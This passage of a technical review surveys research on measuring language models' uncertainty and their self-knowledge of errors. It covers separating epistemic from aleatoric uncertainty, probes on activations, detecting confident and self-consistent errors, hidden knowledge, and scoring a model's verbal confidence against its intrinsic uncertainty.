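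Both arguments fail once questions can have several right answers. The true distribution might match the model's exactly, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. For the 4:3:2:1 split, the epistemic uncertainty would then be ln 10, or 2.30. A formula that takes only the model's answer distribution as input must return the same number in both cases. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would not help, because it would only measure that distribution more precisely.

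This proof applies to semantic entropy and every other score computed from the answer distribution. It doesn't rule out methods that use additional information. By 2024, researchers had tried several such methods, including comparing the model with a larger one, adding a candidate answer to the prompt, and making the question more specific.

### Asking a larger model

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, compared a small model with a larger one from the same family, token by token. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so a small model that hesitates there is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural and a larger model should hesitate as well. From this they built labels that need no answer key:

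1. Take text that neither model saw in training, such as Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended.
2. Keep the tokens on which the small model is unsure, for example those with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats).
3. Run the large model on the same text.
4. If the large model's entropy is close to zero, label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model is about as unsure as the small one, label it "aleatoric-like".

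In the main experiment, they dropped the tokens that fell between these two outcomes. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token, because any model's predictions tend to be uncertain after a full stop.

A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.94 when the 30-billion-parameter version served as the large model. A threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54, so the probe detected more than the small model's uncertainty. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia but still reached 0.82 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. Keeping the tokens in between made the task harder, and accuracy in one test with the 65-billion-parameter model fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

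These results are good evidence that a small model's activations carry information about whether a text has one natural continuation or many. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe predicts whether a *larger model* would be confident, and that may depend mostly on the kind of text. For example, a probe could learn to label the next token "knowable" wherever a date or surname is likely to follow, without any access to what the small model knows.

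The label also depends on the choice of large model. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models had gaps in their knowledge, which the scheme records as aleatoric uncertainty. If Q2 asks for an obscure fact that neither model has learned, it gets the same label as Q4. The opposite mistake can also happen. If the larger model always gives the same one of Q4's four good answers, the small model's harmless variation would count as missing knowledge.

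### Repeating a candidate answer

A model that lacks knowledge might also be easier to sway. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure epistemic uncertainty by asking a question again with earlier answers in the prompt. If a question simply has several answers, seeing one of them shouldn't change the model's beliefs about the rest, but a model that is guessing may take the suggested answer as new information and repeat it.

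Ahdritz and colleagues tried a similar test on single tokens. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they added the token to the end of a copy of the text and placed that copy before the original, with a separator so that the two looked like different documents. Then they measured how much the entropy of the next prediction fell.

They first checked the principle on a small model trained from scratch on artificial questions. Half the questions had a fixed random answer, which the model could memorise, and the rest got a new random answer each time. A marker in each question showed which kind it was. When given a suggested answer, the trained model copied it on the first kind of question, whether or not the suggestion was right, and ignored it on the second.

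Real language has no such marker, and the results were much less clear. For LLaMA 7B, with the 30B model providing the labels, the test had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy. The AUROC dropped to 0.61 when the 30B model was tested with labels from the 65B model. On Pythia, another family of open models, the test did no better than ordinary entropy. Removing the separator also eliminated nearly all of the test's advantage on LLaMA 7B, and a test that depends this much on formatting is hard to trust as a label.

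A more basic problem is that being easy to sway is only partly a sign that a model lacks the fact in question. It is also partly a general tendency of the model, which further training can change. Models sometimes adopt a claim from the prompt even though they would have answered correctly without it, and sometimes they stick to what they learned in training.

### Making the question more specific

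Some questions have several answers only because they leave something out. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the question of who is the president of "this country". Their method generates several clarifications, each naming a country, and asks the model the clarified questions. It then splits the entropy of the combined answers into two parts:

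total entropy = disagreement between the clarified versions + average entropy within each version.

Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications, country A and country B. The model always gives the same name for country A, but gives two other names equally often for country B.

- Combined, the three names have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which makes a total entropy of 1.04.
- The entropy is 0 for country A and 0.69 for country B, so the average is 0.35.
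- The remaining 0.69 is disagreement between the two versions.

The disagreement is aleatoric because the question doesn't name a country. The 0.35 that remains after clarification is epistemic because the model doesn't know who is president of country B.

This formula comes from an older method that varies the model and keeps the question fixed, and under that method the same numbers have the opposite meaning. Suppose two separately trained models answer one clear question, the first always with the same name and the second with two other names equally often. The total is again 1.04 and the disagreement 0.69, but the disagreement now counts as epistemic, because the models would agree if both had learned the true distribution. Any spread left within each model would then come from the question itself. A paper that reports a "disagreement term" therefore has to specify what it varied.

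Training several large language models just to compare them is rarely practical. Hou and colleagues instead tried to imitate different models by changing the worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt. Their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was hardly higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, so they turned to clarifications.

Clarification works only if the question is unclear. Tomov and colleagues, for example, ask for one essential component of the fire triangle. The question is clear, but heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. If Q4 is like this, clarifying it adds nothing useful, the answer distributions don't differ between versions, and the whole 1.28 ends up in the term for missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues say that the remaining entropy is epistemic only if an unclear question is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they mainly recommend the method for estimating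 the aleatoric part.

### Tests on questions with several answers

Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers evaluated uncertainty scores almost entirely on questions with a single answer. *MAQA* (2024) introduced a dataset of questions with several correct answers and was early to report that the scores' AUROCs fell when such questions replaced single-answer ones. The drop was much smaller on AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguously worded questions, most of which still call for one answer.

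Tomov and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their formula for epistemic uncertainty requires the true distribution p∗ for each question, which they estimated from how often Wikipedia states each fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They added the estimated distributions to MAQA and AmbigQA to create MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗.

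They then tested six open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The scores in the table measure how often a method ranks the question with higher epistemic uncertainty above the one with lower uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all six models, except in the last row, where it covers two ensembles, one of three base models and one of their three instruction-tuned versions.

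| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeating earlier answers (Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues) | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

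Every method loses most of its advantage over guessing on at least one of the two ambiguous sets. The second row is particularly disappointing because Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed that method for questions with several answers. Its scores are close to those of semantic entropy on all three datasets, so the two may be measuring much the same thing. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods ranked the models' epistemic uncertainty backwards.

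The evidence on probes is less conclusive than Tomov and colleagues suggest. They interpret the results to mean that activations offer nothing beyond the answer distribution, but their proof doesn't cover activations. The linear probe also beat semantic entropy on MAQA∗ for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. The margin is small, and all six models answered the same 468 questions, so this may not mean much. But it leaves open whether a better probe, or one trained on more data, would find information that the answer distribution lacks.

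The low scores are also compatible with the 0.94 that Ahdritz and colleagues obtained, because the two probes had different tasks. Their probe sorted clear-cut cases into two kinds of uncertainty, while the low-scoring probe had to rank questions by how far a model's answers were from the true distribution. A model could represent well whether a question has one answer and still contain little information about how much it knows.

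Distance from p∗ may also be the wrong target. Suppose a model always answers "oxygen" to the fire triangle question. It is never wrong, but it gives heat and fuel a probability of zero, so its epistemic uncertainty by this formula is infinite. Users wouldn't mind, and a label for self-knowledge of *errors* shouldn't count this as an error. Tomov and colleagues checked their counts against other text collections and found close agreement, but they concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach such frequencies even with unlimited data. Their results are strong evidence that uncertainty scores don't track this distance, but weaker evidence that the scores fail to predict wrong answers.

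### Uncertainty and hallucination

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran 46 uncertainty estimators on four benchmarks and found that their link to hallucination was often weak and varied a great deal.

How well the methods worked depended mostly on the task. On short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, all six families of methods did better than chance on average. On RAGTruth, where people marked statements that a supplied document did not support, most methods performed close to chance. The ranking of the methods also changed more between benchmarks than between models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation) averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between benchmarks for a given model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same benchmark.

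For Llama-2 13B on RAGTruth, none of the 46 estimators predicted hallucination better than the number of tokens in the response, which had an AUROC of 0.75. A longer response has more places to go wrong, and the share containing an unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

All three models in the study date from 2023, because RAGTruth has human annotations only for responses from models of that period, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. The estimators would probably do poorly on some of these benchmarks with any model. RAGTruth counts a true statement as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it, even though the model may know the fact and have no reason to be unsure of it. Another benchmark asks about things that don't exist and checks whether the model rejects the premise, which depends on how its developers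 trained it to respond as well as on what it knows. The estimators did best on short factual questions, where the label comes closest to measuring whether the model knows the answer. The study is a good argument against using any uncertainty score as a general hallucination detector, but it doesn't show that the scores fail to measure uncertainty.

### Can the two kinds be separated at all?

The distinction itself may cause some of the difficulty. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be uncertainty that more information can't reduce, but whether information would help depends on what one holds fixed. Hou and colleagues treat the question about the president of "this country" as a standard case of aleatoric uncertainty, since training would not reveal which country the user means. Tomov and colleagues exclude such cases because a clarification resolves them, and reserve the term for questions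 like the one about the fire triangle. The same question can therefore get a different label depending on whether the model is allowed to ask the user for clarification.

Open-ended requests, such as describing a city, have no list of acceptable replies and no obvious p∗. A single sentence may also mix both kinds of uncertainty, for instance when the model could mention any of several buildings and is unsure of each one's date. The label used by Ahdritz and colleagues does not cover such mixtures. They suggest in a footnote that one can often find a single token at which the model commits to something it is unsure about. This seems reasonable for a date or a name, but less so for a summary whose overall emphasis is wrong.

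The objection is convincing against any method meant to give one exact split for all text. It matters less for short factual questions, where people can usually agree on which answers are acceptable. To predict errors on those questions, a researcher can skip the full decomposition and label each question with the chance that the model gives an *unacceptable* answer. That chance is about 0.6 for Q2 and 0 for Q4, and it stays at 0 even if the model always gives the same one of Q4's four acceptable answers.

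For longer text, the closest equivalent is to break a response into separate claims and check each one. In one of the benchmarks that Agnimo and colleagues used, a language model extracts the claims and compares them with Wikipedia passages. A response is then no longer marked wrong for which building it mentions, but a wrong date still counts as an error. The label again depends on a grader and a source of reference facts, either of which can be faulty.

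## Labelling errors the model makes with confidence

Checking a response claim by claim doesn't help with errors like the one on Q3, where the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. If answers are labelled by correctness, a probe has to distinguish this one from the equally consistent right answer to Q1. That may be impossible, because if the model learned a false claim from its training text as firmly as the true one behind Q1, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer to Q3 as wrong.

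Ten identical wrong answers can have other causes, though. The model might have also learned the right answer but fail to produce it with this wording, or it might have learned nothing about the subject and give a default guess. In either case, a probe could find a sign of the error. Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by repeating the question, testing whether the model has learned the right answer, and tracing which part of the question led to the wrong answer.

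Confident errors are common enough to matter. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six models to decline questions on which their confidence was low, but wrong answers too confident for the method to catch still made up 36% of all items. Newer systems also make confident errors, though the pattern varies a good deal between models. When *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used several models as hallucination detectors, the mistakes of two GPT-6 models were most frequent in the highest confidence band, while another model, clef, made only 10% of its mistakes at a confidence of 0.9 or above.

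### The same wrong answer every time

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by how a model's answers vary. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and applied the rules in the table. They then trained a probe to recognise each category from the model's activations for the greedy answer alone. The last column gives the probes' AUROCs across four models.

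| Category | Rule for the 30 samples | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | a right and a wrong answer appear at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
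| Many answers | more than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Q3 is consistently incorrect. If Q2 and Q4 kept their 4:3:2:1 split over 30 samples, both would count as "two competing", although the model makes no mistake on Q4.

The probes detected scattered answers well but repeated wrong answers poorly. A probe that mainly measures how settled the model is on an answer would produce this pattern, because it would confuse consistently incorrect answers with consistently correct ones. The threshold for "consistently" is loose, though, at 15 identical answers out of 30.

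*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter rule. An error is self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. Any other error is inconsistent. Even under this rule, the label depends partly on chance. If each sample has a 95% chance of matching the greedy answer, all 15 match only 46% of the time, rising to 86% if the chance is 99%.

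Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, like the one on Q3, therefore make up a larger share of the answers that a correctness label marks as wrong in larger models.

Wrong reference answers are probably not the main cause of this trend. They could produce it, since a model that knows the right answer will repeat it and be marked wrong each time. But if they were the main cause, two strong models should share most of these "errors". Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

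Tan and colleagues built two test sets to compare detectors, one in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and one in which they were all inconsistent errors. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
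| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy's failure on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. They barely vary between samples, while some right answers do vary, so the errors look *more* reliable than the right answers and the AUROC can drop below 0.5. Any other score that tends to track agreement between samples will also perform worse on these errors.

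It would be fairer to compare confident errors with equally confident right answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) made this comparison for answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, which is close to guessing. The entropy of the model's final output distribution, which reflects how the small remaining probability is spread over other tokens, had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. So some very confident answers still carry a weak sign of error.

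Similarly, the probes in Tan and colleagues' tests did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, but still clearly better than guessing, even when trained on the other dataset. P(True) was less reliable, which is unsurprising because models often endorse their own wrong answers when asked.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on *its* activations, and combined the two scores:

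combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second,

where λ is the weight that works best on validation data. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the first model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88, with a λ of 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model the best λ was 1, so the first model's activations contributed nothing.

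This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the extra information comes from a model that didn't give the answer. A probe on a second model with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.81 by itself, close to the 0.83 from the probe on the answering model. This gives a reason to doubt that the answering model's probe relies on anything private to that model.

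### Errors despite knowledge

Repeating a question in the same wording shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but not whether it also knows the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) therefore started with questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then placed those questions in a different prompt and checked how certain the model was of any wrong answers it gave.

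In one prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. Another contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test. Alice is smarter, but Bob has to answer. In 10% to 40% of the resulting errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold.

An obvious objection to the second prompt is that the model may be playing Bob rather than making a mistake. Language models continue texts, and in a plausible continuation of this story Bob gets some questions wrong.

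The follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, largely answers this by adding plainer prompts. The procedure for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was:

1. Ask each question with three worked examples in the prompt, and collect six answers, one greedy and five sampled at temperature 0.5.
2. Treat the right answer as known if all six match the reference and as unknown if none do. Drop the remaining questions, which were 3% to 5% of the total.
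3. Put the known questions into other prompts, with one worked example instead of three.
4. Label any wrong answer to these as an error despite knowledge.

Errors despite knowledge occurred on about 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries. Prompts that only asked for accuracy caused nearly as many of these errors as the Alice and Bob prompts (5.3% and 6.2%, respectively, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA). For example, Gemma 2 9B correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron" in the knowledge test, but answered "pentagon" when told to be fully correct and factual. Since the new prompts also had fewer worked examples, the change in wording may not explain all of these errors.

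To split errors by certainty, Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold *t* that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*),

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Because wrong answers are rarer in practice, using the natural mix would have given a lower threshold and more "certain" errors. Combining knowledge and certainty gives four categories:

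| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer known** | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| **Right answer not known** | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

High-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and measure. With the plainer prompts, errors despite knowledge occurred on roughly 4% to 11% of known questions, so confident ones occurred on something like 0.3% to 5%. On Natural Questions, the confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they are not just noise. Still, most of the errors labelled confident under at least one of the two prompts were not labelled confident under both.

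The whole scheme depends on the assumption that six answers reveal what a model knows. To test it, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations at the last answer token over right answers (F) and over wrong answers (H), and added a multiple of the difference to each activation E:

E′ = E + α(F − H).

The researchers applied steering in the 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best separated right from wrong answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already contains the right answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors the model made despite knowing the right answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions where the right answer counted as unknown.

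The difference was consistent across models and prompts, which is good evidence that the two groups differ, but it doesn't show that each label is correct. Steering failed to correct roughly four in five of the errors labelled as made despite knowledge, and it corrected a few that it should not have been able to fix. The six-answer test probably misses some knowledge that another wording would bring out.

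Splitting errors this way also reveals weaknesses that are not visible in an average. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on errors overall, but much worse on errors the model made confidently despite knowing the answer. Probes did better on these errors, and adding more of them to a probe's training data improved it slightly.

If Q3 gave the same wrong answer under the conditions of the knowledge test, the answer would count as an "uninformed guess", an odd name for a false claim that the model may have learned very thoroughly. Simhi and colleagues put memorised falsehoods and confident inventions in the same cell, although only an invention is likely to leave a trace of missing knowledge.

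### Asking the question in other words

A wrong answer to all six attempts with one prompt is weak evidence of ignorance. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from a wrong answer and look for any wording that corrects it. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, and labelled the error by what turned up:

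- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*.
- If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, which they do not count as hallucination.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*.

The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researcher tries. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is only an upper limit on the share of questions the model cannot be made to answer correctly. Kim and colleagues found that labels from about ten paraphrases agreed fairly well with those from all 30 (Cohen's κ, which measures chance-corrected agreement, was about 0.8).

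Instructions made a much bigger difference. Without an invitation to express doubt, 36% of errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. This suggests that the model would admit doubt on most of the questions first counted as confabulations if the prompt allowed it. A dataset of confident errors should therefore always specify whether the model could decline to answer.

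The bar for the semantic illusion label is low, since one right answer is enough. Suppose a model has no real knowledge but guesses right 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten and a 79% chance in thirty. For typical questions in this category, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. Many of these right answers could reflect knowledge that only some wordings bring out, but others are presumably lucky guesses. *HACK* instead requires six right answers out of six.

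Like Simhi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that errors were easier to correct when the model could access the relevant knowledge. Of the errors detected by seven uncertainty-based methods, on average about 30% of semantic illusions were then corrected, compared with 4% or less of confabulations. When the model could say "I don't know", few confabulations remained, and the methods missed half of them. The uncertainty signals that worked best on confabulations came from internal activations.

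### Right answers that the model never gives

Sampling can fail to reveal an answer that the activations favour. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among a model's 30 answers to each question. Its choices were 30 to 40 points more accurate than greedy decoding in some categories, including questions with many different answers. Some of that gain comes from how they sorted the questions. If a model mostly gets a question wrong, the greedy answer is usually wrong too, and almost any other way of choosing would do better. Still, the probe must have picked up information that the most probable answer did not reflect.

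Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by whether a score computed from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

This measure resembles an AUROC for a single question. Scores for "external" knowledge, such as P(True), are based on the model's token probabilities, while scores for "internal" knowledge can use its activations. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

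In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and a linear probe on the activations in all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first overall.

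Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models, adding the reference answer by hand if it did not appear among 1,000 samples. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

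A wrong answer in every sample, as on Q3, therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer. It is less clear how much of this knowledge is hidden, partly because other researchers argue that most of what such probes find already shows in the output probabilities. The definition also depends on which score is used, so a better prompt for P(True) could reduce the gap without any change in the model.

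The study covered only four kinds of fact: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Hidden knowledge is also not quite the same as self-knowledge of errors because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. A model that doesn't know who makes the B58 could still contain evidence that its answer is a guess.

### Tracing the answer back to the question

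*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) labels errors by how the model produces them. When a model correctly completes a sentence about a person, its early layers build up information about that person, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues suspected that some errors arise in the same way, when the model retrieves something strongly associated with the person that is not the answer.

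Researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a named person. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how far the output distribution shifted. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*.

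LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so associated errors were 16% of all errors. But the threshold for counting an error as associated is high, because it is the average dependence on the name among correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so some "unassociated" errors depend on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

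The mix of errors also depends on how popular the people in the questions are, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors may therefore be more common in everyday use than in a test set full of obscure names.

Detectors had much more trouble with associated errors. For LLaMA, each test compared correct answers with one kind of error:

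| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. A model trained to refuse unassociated errors refused 82% of new unassociated errors, while one trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new associated errors. The first model also refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of correct answers. It had apparently learned to refuse when it didn't draw on knowledge about the person, which didn't help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

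Part of this is circular. If researchers label errors as associated because attention to the name matters, they will find that attention to the name matters for those errors. This way of labelling may also affect the detection results. An output distribution concentrated on one name can shift more when the information is blocked than one that is already spread out, so the label may favour confident errors from the start. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues report that associated errors have low entropy, like correct answers.

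They acknowledge the circularity and offer checks that don't depend on blocking attention. Corrupting the internal representation of either the name or the last token disrupted associated errors and correct answers alike, but had much less effect on unassociated errors. The name representations had almost the same average magnitude for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the last-token activations for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers.

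These checks make it likely that associated errors and correct recall share much of the same process. The broader claim that internal states mainly reflect recall and not truth is slightly stronger than the results support, because an AUROC of 0.69 is weak but well above guessing. Cheang and colleagues also used last-token activations from a single layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the tokens of the answer itself. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on those tokens reached 0.85, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the response.

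### One error under several labels

Cheang and colleagues illustrate associated errors with the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, though their data contained no birthplaces. Obama has strong ties to Chicago, but he was born in Honolulu. The error can get quite different labels depending on which model makes it.

Suppose Model A has learned that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. When asked directly, with three worked examples, it answers "Honolulu" six times out of six. But when completing the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it gives "Chicago" in 18 of 30 samples and "Honolulu" in the other 12. Model B has learned that Obama was born in Chicago and gives that answer every time, however the question is worded. Blocking attention from Obama's name changes both models' output a great deal.

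| Scheme | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | wrong | wrong |
| Orgad and colleagues | consistently incorrect | consistently incorrect |
| Tan and colleagues | inconsistent | self-consistent |
| Simhi and colleagues | error despite knowledge | error without knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues | semantic illusion | confabulation |
| Cheang and colleagues | associated | associated |

The two repetition-based schemes disagree about Model A because one requires only half the samples to match and the other requires all of them. The knowledge test separates the models, but blocking attention does not, because both models draw on what they learned about Obama. Labelling an error "associated" therefore doesn't mean that the model knows the right answer. An error can also be self-consistent without being associated, for instance if a model completes the same sentence about an unknown person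 with "New York" every time.

Q3 could be an error like Model B's or a stock guess. It could even be a milder version of Model A's error, if rewording the question would produce the right answer. The ten samples are consistent with all three explanations, and telling them apart would require paraphrases of the question or access to the activations.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) divides hallucinations into four types of its own. It recommends comparing the answer with outside evidence for errors like Model B's. A model can stay confident and self-consistent when it makes such errors, so its uncertainty is a weak guide to them.

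## Using the model's own confidence as the label

Model B has firmly learned that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, so it has no uncertainty to report. Under a correctness label, its confident "Chicago" still counts as a failure of self-knowledge. Some researchers therefore compare the confidence a model expresses with the model's own uncertainty rather than with an answer key. By this standard, a report is good if it matches how strongly the model favours its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

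Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva set out this standard in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They tested commercial models on two sets of short questions and found that the models often sounded sure of answers that further samples contradicted. In 2026, Yona and colleagues based a general argument about hallucination on this idea.

### The case for an inside standard

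Models make fewer factual errors than they used to, but Yona and colleagues attribute this mostly to models having learned more facts, and little to models better recognizing what they don't know. They conjecture that no confidence signal separates right from wrong answers well enough for a model to withhold only its errors, so a model that declined to answer when unsure would also withhold some correct answers. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

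To measure how many right answers this loses, they simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so the error rate among the answers it gives is higher. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model would answer 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of its answers would be wrong.

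The simulation is sound, but the conjecture behind it is harder to establish. Grading mistakes lower measured AUROCs, so they may account for part of the gap. Some researchers also think models represent truth internally and that better probes will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single representation of truth covers every rare fact, though they think the search is worthwhile.

They propose redefining hallucination as *confident* error, which gives the model the option of hedging an answer instead of stating it flatly or declining to give one. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it declines to answer, users lose the 60 right answers. If it states all 100 flatly, it makes 40 confident errors. If it hedges them all, users get the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning. This works only if answers given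 with a confidence of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. Researchers can compute the label without an answer key, but they need one to find out whether the hedges help users.

Yona and colleagues also argue that the goal is achievable, because the model only has to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose a suitable hedge, without working out whether the answer is true. They expect this ability to matter for agents that can search the web, which need some measure of their own uncertainty to decide when to search.

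### Scoring a single answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the response into separate assertions.
2. Estimate the intrinsic confidence in each assertion A by sampling more answers to the same question: conf(A) = 1 − (share of samples that contradict A).
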